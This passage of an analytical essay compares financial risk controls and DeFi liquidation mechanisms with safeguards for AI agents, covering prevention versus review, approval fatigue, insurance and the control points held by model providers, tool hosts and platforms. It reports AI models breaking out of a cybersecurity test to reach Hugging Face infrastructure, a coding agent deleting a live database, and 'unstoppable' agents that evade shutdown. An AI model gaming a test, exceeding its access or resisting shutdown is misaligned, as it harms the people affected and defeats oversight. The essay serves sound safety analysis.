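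Profit is a less reliable measure than this contrast suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The paper describes a trading system that must maximise returns while keeping its value-at-risk under a limit. Value-at-risk at the 99 percent level is a loss that the trader should exceed on no more than one day in 100, and it doesn't measure how much the trader could lose on that day.

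A hypothetical trading strategy earns $10,000 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $5 million on the other. Its value-at-risk shows no loss, because the disaster comes on only half a percent of days. Its profits look excellent for months, although on average it loses about $15,000 a day. A system searching for high returns at low measured risk may find such a strategy without any intention to deceive. A human trader might find it too, but Brunnermeier points out that the human also has to think about their career, their reputation and possible prosecution.

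Test scores have the same weakness. Brunnermeier recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking got onto the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A test score is as precise a number as a trader's profit, but no one could have inferred the break-in from a high score.

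Finance therefore still has an advantage here, though a smaller one than it first appears. Many bad strategies lose money visibly, and a loss limit then stops them even if no one understands what went wrong. Owners of agents with open-ended goals lack even this simple first check and have to judge the work itself.

### What the proof about prevention assumes

Nagaraj and Lee back their conclusion about irreversible harm with a theorem. An owner in their model can pay for three protections. Review catches and blocks harmful actions, reversibility limits or undoes the damage, and prevention makes a class of actions impossible. The owner also sets a limit on expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions. Unlike value-at-risk, this measure reflects how large the worst losses are. For the same simulated sessions, with no protection, value-at-risk was about $17,000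 and expected shortfall was about $166,000.

Suppose a catastrophic action costs at least θ dollars and occurs in a share p of sessions, where p is below 1 percent. Without prevention, the expected shortfall is then at least

θ × p / 0.01

In the paper's example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 (θ) and occurs in about 0.59 percent of sessions (p). The worst 100 of 10,000 sessions then include about 59 catastrophes, so the average loss across those 100 sessions is at least $29,500, well above the owner's limit of $2,500. In the simulation, this average was about $148,000 because many catastrophes cost far more than the minimum. More spending on review or reversibility can't bring the average below $29,500, since neither affects θ or p. In the cheapest mix that met all the owner's limits, prevention removed 99 percent of the catastrophic actions, although it was the most expensive of the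 three protections.

Review has no effect on p because Nagaraj and Lee's theorem explicitly assumes that review can't stop a catastrophic action. They concede that if review blocks such actions with probability q, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q, and that the strict conclusion is "not a universal law" but has to be defended for each system. With their numbers, review would have to block about 98.3 percent of catastrophic actions to lower the minimum from $148,000 to $2,500, which is demanding but not impossible.

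An earlier simulation in the same paper does let review block catastrophes. With enough review, the rate fell to about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, below the owner's limit of one in 1,000. But as Nagaraj and Lee note, a service with a million sessions a year would still have about 660 catastrophes. The simulation seems a better argument for prevention than the theorem, because it assumes review can block catastrophes and shows how much harm can still get through.

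Much then depends on where the check takes place. If an agent sends $80,000 to an account abroad and a supervisor reads the log an hour later, the money has gone. If every such payment waits a day, the supervisor can cancel it, so the delay makes an irreversible action reversible for 24 hours. If the bank requires a second person's signature, the agent can't make the payment on its own.

The theorem has no obvious place for the delay, but the signature counts as prevention on the paper's own terms, because the paper's examples of a preventive boundary include sending an irreversible action down a separate path with its own authorisation. If approval counts as prevention, though, the claim that only prevention works is close to true by definition, since an irreversible action can only be stopped before it happens. The claim is still useful as design advice, because it means that the check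 has to come before the action and the agent must have no way around it.

Other designers have reached similar advice without using the theorem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends requiring more evidence and independent review before actions whose effects are harder to repair. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes of reversibility and describes a software gate that by default asks before any action in the three classes hardest to undo. Sorting actions this way is difficult. For example, restoring a saved copy of a file undoes the agent's edit but can also erase a colleague's later work.

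Experiments give some support to approval steps. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, almost all with a matching control that lacked only the hazard blamed for the harm. Five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. None of the models caused harm in the versions where a user had to confirm actions.

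The user in those versions was a simulation that approved only what the task required, however many requests it received. People who see too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". Brunnermeier adds that someone who can't follow an agent's reasoning approves blindly, so the firm gets a person to hold liable without regaining control. Approval can probably come close to 98 percent for rare actions that anyone can understand, such as deleting a company's main database. It is much less likely to for an assistant that sends hundreds of messages a day, any one of which might give away a client's investments.

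### Putting a price on harm

Courts routinely award damages for non-monetary harm such as lost limbs, wrongful deaths and breaches of privacy, and insurers sell cover against many of the same events. These payments don't reverse the harm, but bank capital doesn't reverse losses either. A bank that writes off a bad loan never gets that money back, and its capital only ensures that it can still pay its depositors.

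Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't separate harm by agents from financial loss. The catastrophe in the worked example is an irrevocable transfer of money, typically about $80,000, and a bank could hold capital against that as it does against fraud. Even in the worst scenario behind the $148,000 figure, catastrophes cost an average of about $1,480 per session. A sufficiently profitable service could bear that, but the owner's $2,500 limit rules it out.

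The argument is much stronger when money can't fully compensate the person harmed. A patient whose medical records become public may win damages, but the records stay public. A company that sets aside money for such claims protects itself but does nothing for the patient. Nagaraj and Lee are right that a reserve can't replace prevention in such cases, though the reason is as much who suffers the harm as whether it can be undone.

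The threat of damages might still lead companies to take more care. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents have made unauthorised, irreversible actions by agents foreseeable, so a company that deploys an agent can't escape liability by calling the agent's behaviour unpredictable. If courts accept this, they will set damages case by case, after the harm, but a company needs to know the amount beforehand to set a reserve.

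Insurers would have to estimate how likely agents are to cause a loss and how severe it would be. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the ability to make such estimates among the classic conditions for insurability. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to derive them from the observed behaviour of agents, but experience with one kind of agent may not help much with another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) contrasts a start-up's coding agent, which might delete the company's software, with a voice agent that might give a customer harmful financial advice and lead a regulator to intervene.

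Insurers seem wary of AI so far. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that they have already begun to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. It predicts that a broad legal duty to insure would speed this up, and that AI cover would be sold separately. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps.

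*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to building the capital that Nagaraj and Lee say can't exist. Software compares each action an agent proposes with a fixed safe alternative, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve, and calculates a cautious price for the extra risk. The action goes ahead only if that price fits within the remaining budget. In a test on a working database, this prevented losses with all three models when the budget was low. The budget needed to let agents use half the authority they requested varied 22-fold between settings, from databases to airline bookings.

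The scheme doesn't cover promises to outside parties, such as filed legal documents or commitments to suppliers. These are referred to a person because Chen thinks no budget can put a price on reversing them. So a form of capital for agents seems possible for refunds and database changes, but it stops working close to where Nagaraj and Lee would expect.

### Attackers and accidents

Finance has adversaries too. Brunnermeier mentions speculators who bet against a currency that a central bank has promised to defend, and three rogue traders who deceived their employers: Nick Leeson at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS. Banks hold capital against fraud, which they class as operational risk. Nagaraj and Lee themselves say that the methods for operational risk suit the rare and severe failures of agents better than the formula for loans does. An adaptive attacker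 makes any estimate of future losses less reliable and so calls for a larger reserve, but this differs from finance only in degree.

It is also unclear whether attackers are the main danger. Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents in which an agent's decision had caused real-world harm. Only two were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. In July 2025, for instance, Replit's coding agent deleted the database behind a customer's live site because the agent's development work used the same database. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary. Attackers may be prominent in discussions of agent safety partly because of what researchers choose to demonstrate.

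This evidence doesn't refute Nagaraj and Lee, who are concerned with extreme cases rather than typical ones. Victims may conceal attacks, and no catalogue can include a disaster that hasn't happened yet. An attacker who finds words that fool one agent can reuse them on every agent with the same model, a problem that Nagaraj and Lee develop in later chapters. But their finding that attacks account for 98 percent of the worst sessions came from a simulation in which they had decided how much damage an attack would do.

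The most common harm in the catalogue was loss of data, in 32 of the 72 incidents, while 10 involved disclosure. A company with a good backup can restore deleted data, so reversibility would help with the largest group, even though it is useless against catastrophe according to the theorem. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target and having powers that nobody checked. For these, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the credentials for live systems out of the agent's reach. This is prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, and it works equally well against an attacker and an honest mistake.

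No one yet knows realistic values for the expected-harm formula. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and call estimation the central unsolved problem. Incident records alone can't solve it, because estimating h also requires a count of the steps that agents took without incident. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records and found actual harm in 81 of the 336 cases in which a generative AI system had acted. They warn that this share reflects what they collected, not the risk of using an agent.

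More data might not be enough, because h may not be a stable property of an agent. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model almost never caused harm on a task, but the same model on the same task caused harm in a fifth or a third of runs when its surroundings contained one hazard, such as a shared database. A value of h measured in one company's systems could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten in another's. An owner can still use the formula to see that halving the number of records an agent can reach halves the expected harm, but not to decide how large a reserve to hold.

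## The case for safeguards that run without a central operator

A governed market needs an operator, and prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense needs an owner willing to restrict their own agent. Supporters of a third position want safeguards that depend on neither. They would write the rules into shared programs that no single party can switch off or change, so that agents dealing with strangers would be unable to cheat them in certain ways.

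Allen and colleagues argue for safeguards that run without a central operator. Groups of agents have no natural central point of control, they write, because different people build the agents, on different models and for different purposes. People manage in such conditions partly through unwritten rules. A lawyer knows without special training that an invented citation can ruin a good argument, and if a contract leaves something out, a court can fill the gap. AI agents follow unwritten rules less reliably, and the threat of a lawsuit or a bad reputation affects them less. Cryptocurrency designers have long dealt with similar participants, anonymous strangers who may do anything the rules allow. They make some kinds of misconduct mathematically impossible and others too expensive to be worthwhile.

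Shared programs on a blockchain can enforce specific promises, and the simplest example is a payment. But Gong writes that blockchains do not make agents trustworthy, and expects banks and brokers to remain central in regulated finance.

### A payment that waits for proof

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers keep. Computers called validators check transactions and add them to the record. Every validator repeats every calculation, so none can falsify a result alone. This repetition also makes computing expensive, so users pay a fee for each transaction. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out only when the conditions in its code are met.

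Suppose a user's agent wants to hire a coding agent to write a short program that adds up figures from company filings. The two agents agree on a fee of $50, a deadline and a set of tests. The user's agent sends the $50 to a smart contract that contains these terms, and from then on neither side can withdraw it. When the coding agent submits its program, the contract runs the tests. It pays the coding agent if the program passes, and refunds the user's agent if no program has passed by the deadline. The buyer can't refuse to pay for work that passed, and the seller can't take the fee and disappear, even if neither knows who the other is.

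The contract can check only what is on the blockchain. If a payment depends on something outside it, such as whether a flight was late, the contract needs an oracle, a service that brings in outside data. An oracle is often a committee of computers that fetch the data separately and combine their answers. This works as long as only a limited fraction of them, for example fewer than a third, are dishonest. Allen and colleagues point out that even an honest oracle guarantees only where the data came from, so it can show that a weather site reported rain in New York but not that it rained.

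The problem is worse when no test can settle whether the work is good, as with an essay, a code review or an analysis of how a company would fit someone's investments. If the buyer decides, she can read the analysis and then refuse to pay for it. If the contract pays on delivery, the seller can deliver nonsense. If a third party decides, both sides have to trust it. A panel of judges doesn't solve this, because several of them may be false identities belonging to the seller.

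An AI judge would be cheap, and cryptography can make it harder to tamper with. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that lets outsiders check which program ran there. The two agents could agree on a judge in advance and later confirm that only that model had read the essay. Allen and colleagues report that using a sealed area adds less than 7 percent to the cost of running a model with 8 billion parameters. Purely mathematical proofs remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer, but producing one took about a minute for a model several hundred times smaller.

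Neither method shows that the verdict was right. The essay might include text that manipulates the judge. Allen and colleagues say it is an open question how well AI auditors would resist code written to pass an audit while hiding a flaw. Cryptography can assure the parties that nobody replaced the judge, but they still have to trust it to judge well.

A contract also does little to protect against leaks, because withholding a $50 fee can't undo one. A blockchain could even increase the risk, because its records are public by default.

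Safeguards in code should therefore work best when a program can check the outcome and already holds everything at stake. Lending against cryptocurrency comes close to meeting both conditions, and decentralised finance has done it long enough to have a track record.

### How a loan closes itself

A lending program can't check the credit of a borrower who is only an account number, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan, as *Decentralized Finance* (2023) explains. Suppose a program requires collateral worth at least 150 percent of the debt, and a borrower locks up 10 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth $200 each, to borrow $1,000 in stablecoins.

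When ether falls to $145, the collateral is worth $1,450, below the $1,500 minimum. The program then lets anyone repay the debt in exchange for discounted ether. A liquidator, usually a trader with a bot that watches for such chances, pays $1,000 and takes ether worth $1,080. The lenders get their money back, the liquidator makes $80, and the borrower keeps the other $370 of ether and the stablecoins she borrowed.

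This works like a margin call without a broker, however many accounts the borrower has. But it needs an accurate price, a liquidator with cash, and room on the blockchain for the liquidator's transaction. If ether reaches $90 before anyone acts, the collateral is worth $900 and the lenders are $100 short.

*An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) counted 28,138 successful liquidations on four large platforms up to April 2021, involving $807 million of collateral. Some were unwarranted. In November 2020, an irregular price from the oracle of one platform, Compound, set off a large volume of liquidations.

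### MakerDAO in March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain. It issues a stablecoin called Dai, and holders of a second token, MKR, vote on its rules. In 2020 it sold the collateral of failing loans in auctions where each bid had to beat the last. The bidders, called keepers, used bots and paid in Dai.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, ether lost more than half its value. So many people tried to trade that fees on Ethereum rose sharply and transactions stalled or failed. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions and about four active keepers. One was a bot belonging to the Maker Foundation, the non-profit that supported the project, and technical problems kept it from bidding for several hours. Another keeper ran out of Dai. The remaining two began bidding almost nothing and often won because nobody was there to outbid them.

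The research company Whiterabbit found 1,462 auctions of this kind and put the losses at $8.325 million, ForkLog reported. About 5.4 million Dai of that was debt that the auctions should have recovered. Most of the rest belonged to borrowers, who normally get back whatever is left after the sale covers their debt and a penalty. A community member estimated the borrowers' loss at up to $2.5 million, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). That is roughly consistent with the difference between the other two figures.

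The next safeguard worked as intended. When auctions leave a shortfall, the program creates new MKR and sells it, so existing holders pay through a fall in the value of their tokens. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, about 253 Dai each, which almost closed the gap. It is less clear how independent this rescue was of the Maker Foundation, which appeared to have won all of the first 33 auctions, according to The Block's *The Maker Foundation appears to be winning MKR auctions* (2020). The Foundation said it had given some bidders technical assistance.

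MKR holders also voted to change the auction settings and to accept USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle, as collateral. Circle can freeze USDC and does so when authorities request it for sanctions, so the fix gave one company power over part of the collateral backing Dai. MakerDAO maintained that centralised assets do not make the program itself centralised. In September, MakerDAO decided not to compensate the borrowers. A lawsuit already under way accused the foundation of misrepresenting the risks and sought more than $28 million.

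MakerDAO later redesigned the auctions. According to *StableSims* (2022), bidding now starts at a price based on the oracle's, and the price can drop only so far before someone has to restart the auction. Keepers can also bid without their own stock of Dai by using a flash loan, which they take out and repay within a single transaction. These changes address the bids near zero and the shortage of cash, but they make the auctions more dependent on the oracle and don't increase the blockchain's capacity.

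A theoretical model in *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi*, published by the Bank of Canada, suggests that auctions soften the effect of liquidations on prices when taking part is cheap and amplify it when taking part is expensive. In the paper's Ethereum data, auctions did better overall than sales at a fixed discount. But fees rise in a panic, so this safeguard is weakest when borrowers and lenders most need it. A program can offer bidders a profit but can't compel them to take part, and in March 2020 the code ran as written but drew too few bidders.

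### The crash of 10 October 2025

Five years later, a much larger crash hit centralised and decentralised venues on the same evening, with prices falling sharply for about half an hour. Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu (2026), in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, cite $19 billion in reported losses from liquidations. They call this a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. Hyperliquid, a largely decentralised exchange with complete data, accounted for half of the reported total, although it had held 5 percent of outstanding futures positions. Some of that gap must come from missing reports at other exchanges, so the figures can't show which kind of venue was riskier.

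Binance, the largest centralised exchange, had an outage that stopped customers from closing positions. Prices on Binance also diverged from prices elsewhere, and USDe, a stablecoin meant to be worth a dollar, fell to 65 cents there. Customers who had used USDe or two similar tokens as collateral reportedly lost $600 million to liquidations. The central operator had failed its customers, but unlike MakerDAO it then compensated them for part of their losses, announcing $283 million in payments.

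The founder of Aave, the largest decentralised lender, said it liquidated $180 million of collateral within an hour without human intervention (Cryptonewz, *AAVE Sees 64% Flash Crash as DeFi Protocol Endures 'Largest Stress Test'*, 2025). The article calls this a record, but Blockworks lists larger totals for August 2024 ($272 million) and February 2025 ($204 million). Chaos Labs (2025), which then managed Aave's risk, reported a net profit of $1.5 million from the event, although thin trading, high fees and late oracle prices prevented some positions from clearing.

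According to Blockworks, one reason for this success was that Aave's risk managers had fixed the price of USDe inside the system to that of another stablecoin, USDT, long before the crash. The 65-cent price on Binance therefore never triggered liquidations on Aave. If USDe had actually lost its reserves, the same decision would have hidden the loss and left lenders to bear it. The liquidations ran without human intervention that evening, but they relied on a judgement that a few people had made in advance and that happened to suit this crash.

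### Taking from the winners

Many of the liquidations that evening involved perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let traders bet many times the money they put up. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, uses a simple example to show how such bets can leave an exchange short of money. A trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 that a coin will rise. The exchange plans to close her position after a 9 percent fall, when she has $100 left. In a fast crash, it can't sell until the coin has fallen 12 percent and she has lost $1,200. The exchange now owes traders who bet the other way $200 more than she put up.

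An insurance fund usually covers this. When the fund runs out, the exchange closes the positions of winning traders, which is called auto-deleveraging. Several large exchanges, including centralised ones, did this on 10 October. Exchanges that handle well over 95 percent of trading in perpetual futures choose whose positions to close using some version of a formula from the exchange BitMEX, which puts traders with high profits and high leverage first.

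Hyperliquid's version solves the problem of false identities, which affects most safeguards in an open system. It ranks traders by a score that multiplies two ratios, the current price over the trader's entry price and the size of the position over the value of the account. In Chitra's example, a trader holds a $12 million position in a $2.5 million account, a ratio of 4.8, and the price ratio is 1.2, so her score is 5.76. If she splits the position and the money evenly among 100 accounts, each has a $120,000 position and $25,000 in value, and each still scores 5.76. She gains nothing from the extra accounts, so the exchange doesn't need to know who she is. If the exchange ranked traders by total profit, she could move down the list by splitting her position this way.

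The formula is still unfair to traders at the top of the list, because it can close one trader's entire position and leave a nearly identical one untouched. Chitra prefers a rule that takes the same share of profit from every winner, up to a cap. Traders also gain nothing under this rule by splitting their accounts.

Hyperliquid's log for the day records 34,983 forced closings across 19,337 accounts. Chitra estimates that during 12 minutes of the crash, Hyperliquid took about $60 million from winning traders when it needed about $15 million to cover the immediate gap. The $45 million excess is approximate because the reconstruction lacks some of the exchange's internal accounts. No one outside Binance can make the same estimate for that exchange, because its account data are private.

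Some of those who lost positions had not been betting on which way prices would move. They were market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times, according to a Cryptonewz (2026) report on BitMEX's research. Market makers typically hold coins and bet the same amount on a fall, so that gains on one side cancel losses on the other. Auto-deleveraging closed the side that was gaining, which left them holding coins in a falling market with nothing to offset further losses. The rule covered the exchange's shortfall by moving risk to firms that other traders relied on to keep the market going.

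### When people stepped in

Many programs in decentralised finance have an administrator key, a cryptographic key that lets its holders pause the program or change its rules. Often several people hold parts of the key, and a set number of them must agree to use it. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Chitra describes the exchange Hyperliquid as a hybrid because anyone can deposit or withdraw, but a smaller group controls its price feeds, choice of markets and solvency. After an attack involving a token called JellyJelly, Hyperliquid took emergency measures that Chitra thinks would have been nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange.

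An incident at Aave shows what can go wrong when nobody steps in fast enough. Aave's price system limits how quickly the recorded value of certain tokens can rise. According to Value The Markets' *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, a mismatch between a stored exchange rate and its timestamp made the system value one token, wstETH, about 2.85 percent too low. A hypothetical borrower who owes $93 against $100 of collateral, with a debt limit of 95 percent of the collateral's value, would be safe at the true price. At the wrong price, her collateral counts as $97.15, so her debt rises to 95.7 percent of it and a liquidator can take her position. The price control, rather than an attack, caused about $26 million in liquidations.

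People did intervene after an exploit of a token called rsETH, when Aave froze lending of WETH, a form of ether, on several networks. Value The Markets' *Aave Reports on rsETH Exploit Fallout and Potential Bad Debt Risks* gives Aave's estimate of the bad debt as $123.7 million if all rsETH holders shared the loss. Aave set out two ways of handling the debt, and choosing between them means deciding who should pay. Automatic collateral sales can't settle that question when the collateral itself has failed.

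Validators have even more power to intervene, because no transaction takes effect unless they process it. In May 2025, a thief took more than $200 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the thief's accounts, which froze most of the money. After a vote, they adopted an upgrade that moved the frozen funds without the thief's signature. That November, an attacker exploited a flaw in Balancer, a trading program on several blockchains. An exchange on the Berachain blockchain used similar code, and Berachain's validators stopped the whole chain while developers prepared a fix.

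In effect, Sui used a kill switch and Berachain used a circuit breaker. Both protected users, and both were possible because the validators were few enough to coordinate quickly. They also showed that, despite the claim that "no one can take your money," validators could take it if enough of them agreed.

In these cases, programs handled the routine parts of a crisis by themselves, selling collateral, ranking winning traders and issuing new tokens to cover a debt. People stepped in when following the code would have made things worse, because of a theft, a badly designed auction or worthless collateral. A smart contract processes a theft like any customer's withdrawal if the thief meets its conditions.

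People also do much of the work between crises, such as choosing which tokens Aave accepts and how much users can borrow against them. Miller (2026) reports in *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements* that Chaos Labs had done this across Aave's markets since November 2022 and left in April 2026 over disagreements about risk and money. A lender with no central operator can still depend heavily on one contractor.

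### Public rules and contained losses

Defenders can fairly reply that regulated markets need emergency decisions too. During the nickel crisis of March 2022, rising prices threatened to use up the resources the London Metal Exchange held against defaults, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). The exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades its members had already made. Traders on Hyperliquid at least had the formula in advance. Chitra notes that a clearinghouse divides extreme losses largely by hand and leaves disputes to the courts.

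Fixed rules also remove some temptations. *Decentralized Finance* argues that automation prevents intermediaries from taking excessive risks with other people's money, because they have no decisions to make. The obvious supporting example is the 2022 collapse of FTX, a centralised exchange that had used its customers' collateral for other purposes. On a decentralised exchange, customers can see where their collateral is. But auto-deleveraging tempts traders to take larger risks if they know that winning traders will cover part of their losses. Knowing the formula doesn't prevent this and may encourage it.

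Openness has a clearer benefit after a crisis. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) used open-source scripts to collect Aave's 10 October liquidations from four networks, including 886 on Arbitrum, without needing anyone's permission. Chitra could criticize Hyperliquid only because its records were public. In an open agent ecosystem, no supervisor can reconstruct who hired whom, so even partly public records would help a good deal, although they would have to leave out private data.

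The other main defence is that losses stayed largely inside the system. Jenna Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, calls 10 October a stress test that the market broadly passed. Wright is an executive at LMAX Group, a trading company, but Garcia Ocampo and colleagues, of the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, also found no material collapses afterwards. They say the reported losses were similar in size to those from the 2021 failure of the investment firm Archegos, where a handful of banks bore about half the losses.

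This is a point in favour of decentralised finance, but isolation may explain much of it. Large banks still have little direct exposure to cryptocurrency, so the crash had little to spread to. Garcia Ocampo and colleagues warn that these links are growing and that nobody knows much about the institutional investors who were reportedly among the biggest losers. AI agents would be far less isolated from the start, because they are meant to act on the email, software and bank accounts that people already use.

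They would also lack the two conditions that made automatic liquidation possible. A lending program holds the collateral from the start and can look up its price. When an agent writes a poor analysis or leaks a client's data, the program holds at most the fee and has no price to look up. Safeguards in code look most promising for agents when they limit spending, release payment for work that software can test, and keep records that nobody can alter without detection. Gong divides the work similarly, with hard limits enforced close to the agent's digital wallet and people or institutions handling questions of meaning, such as whether a purchase served the owner's purpose.

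The absence of a central operator also protects agents that someone ought to stop. Allen and colleagues describe "unstoppable autonomous agents", which would hold their own money and keep running after their owners lose control of them or disappear. They write that it is an open research question how to shut down such an agent where no single party can intervene. Sui's validators showed one way to cut off an account's money, but it works only where a group small enough to act together can block a transaction, and a system with such a group already has a control point.

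## Where agent ecosystems already have control points

Sui's validators could freeze stolen money because every transaction on that blockchain must pass through them. Agents on the open internet have no such group, but most of what they do still passes through some company. One company runs the model, another hosts the tools, and others move the money or own the website where the agent is shopping. Even in an open ecosystem, then, there can be several companies that could each stop a particular agent. People who disagree about whether to build a centre often disagree first about how much these companies can already do.

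The fifth agent in the earlier example, which leaked a user's list of investments, is a good test case. The user wants the agent stopped but doesn't know who owns it.

### Who can refuse an agent

The company that runs the agent's model is in the best position to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents using information public by the end of 2025. Nearly all depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. If that were true of agents in general, three companies could stop most of them by closing accounts. But the index covers only ready-made, general-purpose products that are popular or come from major developers, so it is weak evidence about agents people build for themselves.

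A model provider also sees more than the other companies do, because whatever the agent reads goes to the model as text and each action begins as the model's output. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It closed the accounts as it found them, over about ten days. But the attackers had divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and a leak can look harmless too. The fifth agent's provider would have seen a list of shares going into a message, but not that the investor had never agreed to share it.

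Closing an account doesn't keep a determined customer out, either. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China states that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Other customers can switch providers, since 9 of the 30 agents in the index let users choose among models from different providers. One provider's refusal to serve a customer may achieve little unless the others refuse too.

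Cutting off an agent's tools is another way to stop it. Many agents reach outside software through tool servers, programs that offer functions such as sending an email or searching a database, usually under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 of these servers and reached 76. Of those, 65 were on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Economists measure concentration with the sum of squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and was 0.736 for these servers. Anything above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated.

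The sample exaggerates the concentration. Smithery, a marketplace that hosts servers for their developers, accounted for 56 of the 76 servers. If all of those were on Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, only 9 of the other 20 were, and the score for those 20 is about 0.275, barely over the threshold. The measurements are also old for this field, since Sohail dates them to June 2025.

Smithery itself has more control over the servers it hosts, because every connection to them goes through its gateway. The gateway required a login from Sohail's software at 53 of the 56 servers. This requirement keeps strangers out but also prevents outside researchers from checking the tools for hidden instructions. Only seven servers in the whole sample could be checked this way.

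In 2025 Cloudflare used its position against Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent called Comet. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was sending undeclared crawlers to websites that had blocked its declared ones, and then began blocking the undeclared crawlers too. According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity's general defence is that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant and so needn't obey rules written for crawlers.

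Websites can also refuse agents, but only those they can recognise. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Of the 30 agents in the index, 6 presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that sites could verify where they came from.

Payment networks are the most obvious control point by analogy with finance, but so far they have had few purchases by agents to refuse. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June 2026, Breeden (2026) observed that consumers and merchants still mainly used agents for recommendations, while people completed the purchases. There seems to be no public case yet of a card network cutting off an AI agent. A network could do it, since it sees the payer, the merchant and the amount, though not the conversation that led to the purchase.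 The nearest precedent is Circle's freezing of its stablecoin for sanctions, which would work equally well on an agent's account. An owner who expects a freeze can use a cryptocurrency that no company issues. But Allen and colleagues concede that crypto still lacks significant traction in payments, so for now an agent that avoids the ordinary networks can't buy from most sellers.

### Registries that list tools without seeing them

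A registry of tool servers could in principle work like an exchange's list of approved contracts. Many large registries already exist. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the Model Context Protocol's official registry in August 2026. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) drew on 17 marketplaces, including Baidu's MCP World with 45,340 entries and MCP Market with 30,136. The lists probably overlap a good deal, so adding them up would overstate the number of servers, and a server removed from one list may still be on several others. Removal from a list also doesn't shut the server down.

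The official registry records a server's name, description and address but not its tools, so a developer can change what a tool does without leaving a trace there. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found 370 that had moved to a different host under the same name. Many of these moves may have been innocent, but the protocol doesn't notify existing users when a server moves.

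The registry also doesn't reflect action taken elsewhere. GitHub, which stores most of the code, had blocked at least one listed server's code over a copyright complaint, and another 2,548 entries pointed to code that was no longer available. All were still in the registry when Kraishan copied it. Even a clear warning would be hard to act on. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), there is no database of known vulnerabilities in tool servers, and no standard configuration file that would show a scanner which servers a program uses.

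Registries are more useful for watching trends. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, classified 177,436 publicly available tools by what they let an agent do. Tools that change something in the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. The study also tracked payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. This kind of monitoring can warn a regulator that agents are about to start moving money. It can't identify which agent moved the money, because the study counted downloads and didn't observe whether an agent then called the tool.

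### What happened on Moltbook

An agent platform has the most direct control, because agents can't meet there without it. Moltbook, a social network for agents, is the best-studied example. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how the site went offline for about 44 hours in early February after security researchers found its database unprotected. The operator cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li had classed some agents as autonomous because they posted at regular intervals, as software on a timer would. About three quarters of these didn't reappear during the study.

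The operator could also act more selectively. Four accounts had been producing 32 percent of all comments, with some posts less than a second apart. After the platform intervened, this activity fell to 0.5 percent of the total.

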